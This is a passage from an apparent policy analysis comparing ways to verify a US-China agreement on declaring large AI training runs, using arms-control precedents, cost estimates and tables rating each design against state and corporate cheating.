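Some arms control treaties protect this kind of watching. Each side promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means and, in some treaties, not to deliberately conceal things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found, among their 33 treaties, ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties such as SALT I, the INF Treaty and START. Two multilateral treaties, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, also protect national technical means.

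The reference agreement has two parties, so it could copy the bilateral clauses. A ban on concealment might forbid undeclared underground data centres and roofs built to hide cooling equipment. SALT I exempted existing construction practices, and an AI agreement would need a similar exemption because some ordinary Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. The two sides could declare such buildings to settle doubtful cases.

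The clauses should not cover hacking. A state that breaks into a laboratory's network to check for an undeclared run could also steal the model, and the laboratory could not tell which the state intended. The older clauses protect only monitoring that respects international law, so they cover ordinary satellite observation but not espionage.

### Accusing without exposing the source

Suppose a Chinese engineer tells American intelligence about a hidden computing cluster that 40 people know about. If Washington publishes the details, Chinese security has only 40 people to investigate, but the cluster's training run continues if Washington says nothing.

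One solution is to find public evidence of the same fact. Korda's *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) recalls that open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* notes that private organisations, not governments, could decide when to disclose the silos. A government that learns of a building from a spy can buy a commercial satellite image of it and publish that instead. This works for a large building, but not for a secret training run inside a declared one.

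An international body can also shield the source. In October 1995 a British minister refused to tell Parliament what other governments had learned from Kamel and referred members to the inspectors' public reports, which took account of Kamel's information (Hansard 1995). Under the reference agreement, a government could privately give the secretariat a location, and inspectors would gather their own evidence there. With a quota of visits like New START's, that government could include the suspicious site among several ordinary ones, so the host could not tell which visit followed a tip.

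Secret tips also allow a government to invent suspicions, so the secretariat should treat a tip as a reason to investigate and never as proof. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest requesting clarification first, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, the other side could demand that the suspected clusters shut down while inspectors investigate. That would stop a 39-day run from finishing during the dispute, but a single false tip could halt a rival's most valuable data centre. The accuser should therefore have to shut down an equal amount of its own computing power until the pause ends.

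## Four verification designs tested against four kinds of cheating

Chip counts, signed records, inspections and defectors each miss some ways of cheating, so the two governments would have to combine them and decide who does most of the checking. They could give that job to competing companies, national agencies, an international inspectorate, or equipment that both sides have built and checked.

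### Companies audit one another

Each laboratory would open its models and training records to a competitor, which would tell both governments whether the laboratory's declarations were true. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to a small version of this in 2026, as first reported in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary, gives the terms. Under a legally binding contract, each company would have tested the other's released models through the interface that paying customers use, and promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that lawyers were already working on contracts when the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons. The two had tested each other's released models once before, in summer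 2025, and published the results.

Such tests could not verify the reference agreement, because a model's answers do not reveal how much computation went into training it. Evaluators who work inside the company could find out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can examine training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators and listed embedded evaluators among five principles for new legislation. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies have also talked about setting common standards.

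### National agencies certify their own companies

Each government would have an agency audit its companies and certify their declarations, and the other government would accept the certificates without repeating the audit. Aviation regulators already accept much of one another's work on the safety of new aircraft.

Asia Society expects the current talks to lead to something similar over at least one to two years, with channels between expert bodies that evaluate models, overseen by diplomats and security officials, rather than a single arms control treaty. Parts of this system already exist. The UN brief notes that the European Union, the United States and China all have bodies that audit AI developers, but Asia Society finds that Beijing still lacks an agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to give the US Center for AI Standards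 and Innovation at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly.

### An international inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, for an AI treaty with many members. It would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Its inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and investigate anomalies elsewhere, and some anomalies would trigger a visit without an accusation from any state. Under the reference agreement, the technical secretariat would play this role. It would have its own staff and use on-site inspections as its main tool.

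### Jointly checked equipment

Verification would rely mostly on network taps, power sensors and a sealed room of computers. Both sides would design the devices and take apart random samples. Inspectors would visit to check the devices or investigate a mismatch.

Harack and colleagues favour this approach and rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Such tools have some support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong also wants third parties to run repeatable tests, and points out that cryptography can prove a fact to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data. The reference agreement could use the same tools to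 check declarations of training runs.

Shih and colleagues, twelve Chinese and Western authors, distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and call the three complementary. Company audits, national certificates and an inspectorate rely mainly on oversight, while joint equipment relies more on proof and infrastructure. The group also stresses that governments must first turn a goal such as safety into concrete, checkable claims. This is easy for the reference agreement because its central claim is a number.

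### How the designs compare

The table rates the protection each design offers in four cases. In the first three, someone trains a model with more than 10^27 operations without declaring it. Ratings marked "record" rest on experience, mostly in other fields, and those marked "conjecture" rest on theory or small trials.

| Design | A firm deceives its own government | A government orders a firm to under-declare | A hidden or exempt military site does the run | The inspecting side spies |
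|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Fair (conjecture) | None (record) | None (record) | Weak (conjecture) |
| National certificates | Fair (record) | None (record) | None (record) | Strong (record) |
| International inspectorate | Fair (record) | Weak (record) | Weak (record) | Fair (record) |
| Joint equipment, with inspections | Strong (conjecture) | Strong at declared sites (conjecture) | None if hidden, fair if exempt (part record, part conjecture) | Strong (conjecture) |

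Joint equipment has the best overall ratings but the weakest evidence. Engineers have tested its parts on a few chips and simulated the rest, and nobody has used them against a government. Even the ratings based on past use are uncertain, because a method that works for aircraft or chemicals may work less well for computation.

### A firm deceives its own government

A national agency has the best tools for this case because it can demand documents and call in the police, but aviation shows the limits of those tools. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration about software in the 737 MAX, which the agency had certified. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model two days before the United States did, but it learned that it could not rely on the certificate only after the second crash.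 An undeclared training run would give foreign governments no warning comparable to a crash.

A competitor has the skill to spot a false record and a commercial motive to report it. However, voluntary audits by competitors would be fragile, because the first company to agree would create evidence against itself. Ehsan quotes Elon Musk, who supports cross-testing, as saying that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A law that bound every laboratory would remove the advantage of staying out. Ehsan also warns that two dominant laboratories could certify each other in a way that keeps smaller firms out without making anyone much safer.

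Companies also want to control what auditors say. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, despite publicly promising them editorial independence. The companies also choose their evaluators. A source told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can be what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Under the reference agreement, auditors would need to report only the existence, location and size of training runs, so there would be less to argue about.

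Competition law is another obstacle. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Exchanging audits is not an agreement to slow down, but company lawyers would probably want Congress to protect it explicitly.

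Company-run checks would also struggle to win public confidence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reports that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

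Inspectors from an international body do not depend on the firm's goodwill, but they would visit rarely and see mostly what the firm had prepared. Joint equipment works better in this case because the firm cannot switch it off unnoticed and its government, which the firm is also deceiving, would want it to work.

### A government orders a firm to under-declare

A national agency's certificate is worthless as evidence when the agency's own government has ordered the cheating. Suppose the agency certifies 95 per cent of honest declarations and 95 per cent of the false ones its government orders. The certificate is then equally likely either way, so it should not change the other side's estimate of the chance of cheating. Syria's national authority submitted a false chemical weapons declaration in this way for more than a decade.

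Audits by companies from the lab's own country have the same weakness, because one government can instruct both the auditor and the lab. A foreign auditor would be more independent but easier to exclude. If a Chinese laboratory had been auditing Anthropic in June 2026, the Commerce Department's export order would have cut off the auditor's access to Anthropic's two most powerful models the same evening.

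An international inspectorate can discover that a declaration is false without being able to correct it. The OPCW had closed only seven of its 26 questions about Syria's declaration when Assad fell. Inspectors at a data centre would count the chips reliably, but with two random visits a year they would have only a 20 per cent chance of being there during a 39-day run. The host would also control the logs.

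Joint equipment is designed for this case. The state would have to disguise the power use, keep the traffic out of the taps or produce false data that match the fingerprints, and do so every week without a mistake. The tests on single chips are encouraging, but in some of them the software failed to detect disguised training. A state would have months to practise on its own copies of the devices, which no test has yet allowed an attacker to do.

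### A hidden or exempt military site does the run

None of the designs places an auditor, inspector or sensor at an undeclared site. The other side has to notice missing chips or suspicious buildings, or hear from someone who knows about the site. Company auditors cannot help, since even Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses the models Anthropic supplies, and civilian agencies have no authority over the army. An inspectorate could demand access, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the almost thirty years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

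An exempt site is easier to check because its location is known. Monitors can count chips at the gate and limit the site's power supply, though this works only if the exemption is too small to allow a forbidden training run. The missile monitoring at Votkinsk is a good precedent for gate inspections, but nobody has tried to count chips this way.

A state that wants to cheat chooses the easiest route, so a design is only as good as its weakest point. Suppose an inspectorate would catch 30 per cent of undeclared runs at declared data centres and 30 per cent at hidden ones. Installing joint equipment might raise the first figure to 80 per cent, but the second would stay at 30, and a state that cared only about secrecy would build a hidden site. The equipment would still make cheating more expensive. Instead of using a declared data centre it already owned, the state would need about 32,000 chips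 that appear in no inventory, 48 megawatts of power and a staff that kept quiet to finish in a year at full speed. Under a duty to warn, the state could lawfully carry out the same run in the open, so all this would serve only to hide it.

This favours spending on the chip inventory before better sensors, because the inventory is the only part of any design that makes it harder to fill a hidden site with chips.

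### The inspecting side spies

National certificates protect secrets best, because no foreigner enters the building. A competitor is the most dangerous visitor, since it knows which details are valuable and can use them immediately. Ehsan adds that a tester who can question a model could use the answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Under the terms Anthropic and OpenAI discussed, this added little risk, because any paying customer can also question the models. The risk would grow if testers had access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

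Evaluators inside a company can take secrets to their next employer. Reuters lists two precautions under discussion: having laboratory staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone from being embedded at two laboratories at once. The first has a precedent, as OPCW inspectors have worked under escort since 1997, but escorts would also discourage engineers from reporting an undeclared run.

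International inspectorates have a mixed record of protecting secrets. OPCW inspectors have made almost 5,000 visits to chemical industry sites, many of them repeat visits, with no publicly known theft of a trade secret. But American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Joint equipment should leak less, because the host can read everything a device sends out. Daley considers it conjecture that such filtering would work across a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

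### Each other's inspectors or neutral ones

Both an inspectorate and the inspections that back up joint equipment need inspectors, and the two governments would have to decide who supplies them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 mechanisms in 33 treaties, drawn from an Uppsala University database that covers 1959 to 2015. Under bilateral treaties, states nearly always send their own inspectors. Inspectors from an institution appear in only 4.9 per cent of cases, compared with 47.4 per cent under multilateral treaties.

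Two states can easily organise mutual visits, but a hundred states could not all inspect one another. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. That advantage applies equally between two rivals, yet the Soviet Union and the United States almost always preferred to send their own people. The database contains 99 mechanisms, so the 4.9 per cent of bilateral ones that used a neutral body number at most four, and we can learn very little from them about how a neutral inspectorate performs between two states.

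The joint agency that Brazil and Argentina have run since the early 1990s falls between the two models. It sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The secretariat of the reference agreement could be organised the same way, with each side's experts inspecting the other under common rules and a common budget. The inspected side would know which side the inspectors were loyal to, and the inspecting side would not have to trust a neutral party.

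The database also shows that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states send to each other. Joint equipment in a two-party agreement would therefore have few precedents. The difference may be due more to what was monitored than to trust. Many bilateral treaties limited missiles and launchers that satellites could see, which reduced the need for cameras, while the IAEA had to watch nuclear material in closed rooms.

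### What the intensity scores measure

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, uses the same database to score the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access carry the most weight, followed by automatic triggers and the number of stages in a weapon's life that the checks cover, then the independence of the inspectors and protection for national technical means. Users of the online tool can change the weights.

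| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (United States and Soviet Union) | 58.69 |
| New START (United States and Russia) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (United States and Soviet Union) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Treaty on Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but there are many exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the scores better than danger does. Washington and Moscow accepted thorough checks because they had equal reason to demand them and equal ability to carry them out.

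The three highest-scoring agreements all relied on the parties' own inspectors, even though independent inspection raises a treaty's score. This supports mutual inspection for the reference agreement. But the scores measure only a treaty's rules, not whether those rules caught anyone cheating or lasted. New START has the second-highest score, yet Russia stopped admitting inspectors under the treaty in 2022.

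The two countries are less evenly matched in AI than they were in missiles. The United States has more large data centres, and its companies have the strongest models, so it has more to reveal and less need for warning. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely on reports and triggered checks, and consider deep access to systems and training data much harder to achieve. The reference agreement's declarations and automatic visits fit that forecast. The main reason to try joint equipment is that it might provide strong evidence without giving people deep access.

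### Cost, intrusiveness and speed

The table compares the designs for the two countries together. The last column assumes a 39-day run at a declared data centre.

| Design | Cost | What outsiders see | Time to build | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Staff time, which the companies pay for | Released models, or the whole training process if evaluators are embedded | Months | None from released models, days from embedded evaluators if the law lets them speak |
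| National certificates | $84 million a year or more for the American agency, and probably a similar amount for a Chinese one | The certificate | At least one to two years | None if the government is cheating |
| International inspectorate | About as much as the OPCW, roughly €83 million a year, plus higher salaries for AI experts | Buildings, chips and selected records | Less than a year with borrowed inspectors, perhaps four with a new organisation | A 20 per cent chance of catching the run under way |
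| Joint equipment, with inspections | Perhaps $1.3 billion to install, plus inspectors | Short records that the host has read | Up to five years | About two weeks |

The installation cost is a rough guess. If each advanced chip and its share of the building cost $40,000, the smallest data centre open to inspection would cost about $1.3 billion. Equipment at one per cent of that would cost $13 million per site, or $1.3 billion for 100 sites. Governments could make operators pay, as they already do for other safety equipment, and one per cent would add little to their costs.

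The times given for setting up an inspectorate come from two treaties. The INF Treaty was signed in December 1987, and American inspectors reached Votkinsk the following July. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Apart from company audits, borrowed inspectors are therefore the only option that could start within a year of signature.

The two weeks in the last row allow up to seven days for the next weekly record to arrive and seven more for inspectors to gain entry. This would leave 25 days of a 39-day run in which to protest, demand a pause or respond in kind. Sending records daily would add six days but reveal more about when the site was busy.

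### The sceptics' case

Many observers doubt that either government will admit the other's inspectors or devices. According to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials had hoped to hold separate AI talks before Xi's visit in September and to set up a working group of experts with authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI got only part of a meeting about trade. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advises low expectations and quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but argues for building channels now because the two governments will need them later.

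OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes the opposite view and told Fortune in September that a deal would be "like a one-page document". Even if the promise fit on one page, the rules for verifying it would not. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification rules take up about a hundred pages.

A government that refuses access may later allow it. In 1964 the Soviet Union would not let Americans inspect its rockets, but in 1988 it let thirty Americans live beside a missile factory. That change took 24 years and a leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted arms control for his own reasons. AI develops too fast for negotiators to wait that long.

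Daley's feedback loop, in which better monitoring also makes spying more rewarding, would remain even if both governments were willing, but some designs are more exposed to it than others. Nobody can limit what an embedded evaluator or a visiting expert remembers, or what a better AI system might later infer from an expert's notes. A device that sends a fixed number of bytes each week can leak no more than that, however clever the analyst. An analyst could still combine the device's records with other intelligence, so the agreement would also need Daley's limit on how long anyone may keep those records.

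A sceptic could also accept all this and say that a duty to warn is too weak to be worth the trouble. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take a similar position. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances by limiting the scale of training and banning some research, while leaving today's safe applications available. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

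A halt would change the ratings in the table. It would make declared data centres easier to check, because any large training run would break the rules and a sensor would only need to tell training from the ordinary use of models. It would also make hidden sites a much more serious threat, because an honest state would have stopped building and could lose its position to a single undetected run. A halt would therefore need strong protection against hidden sites, where every design in the table is weakest, and checks on researchers as well as chips.

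### What could begin now

Some steps need neither a treaty nor new technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States and China share information about emerging threats and methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to discover new pathogens. Officials could do this in the intergovernmental dialogue, and unofficial experts could handle the less sensitive parts. Harack and colleagues rate sharing knowledge of AI risks as verifiable today, provided the sender accepts that the other side may misuse it. They rate a system for detecting and responding to computational emergencies as unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of work. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September is closest to this kind of system.

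Each government could also count the chips on its own territory. An inventory takes years to get right, helps with domestic tasks such as planning electricity supply, and doesn't have to be shown to a rival. Each government could also start changing the laws that would block cooperation, such as China's ban on giving data to foreign authorities and the US president's power to refuse inspections. Embedded evaluators already work at Anthropic, and their experience will show whether outsiders can follow a training run closely without taking away its secrets.

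Taps, power sensors and the sealed room need joint trials before anyone writes them into an agreement. In July 2026, senior figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools, according to Amodo, which is building one. The best precedent for a trial is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they had never ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that year.

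An AI version could use three commercial data centres in each country that hold no military work. Both sides would install the same devices, and each site would send one record a week, for a total of 312 a year. If the true false-alarm rate were one per cent or higher, the chance of a year with no false alarms would be less than 5 per cent. A year without one would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below one per cent, which is low enough for automatic inspections to be practical. To test detection, each side's engineers could try to get disguised training runs past the other side's devices. If the devices caught 60 attempts out of 60, the two governments could be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 95 per cent of attempts of that kind. The governments would learn less about methods the engineers did not try, and each would have a reason to hold back its best one.

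To keep such trials honest, Daley suggests that the two sides agree in advance on what kind of attacker to test against, disclose who pays, let independent teams repeat the work and publish the margin of error. A panel both sides trust would examine the sensitive results, so that the report did not teach anyone how to cheat. He thinks the work could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, in short cycles that the participants can revise. Chinese engineers would need to take part from the start, because almost all of the research so far has been done outside China.
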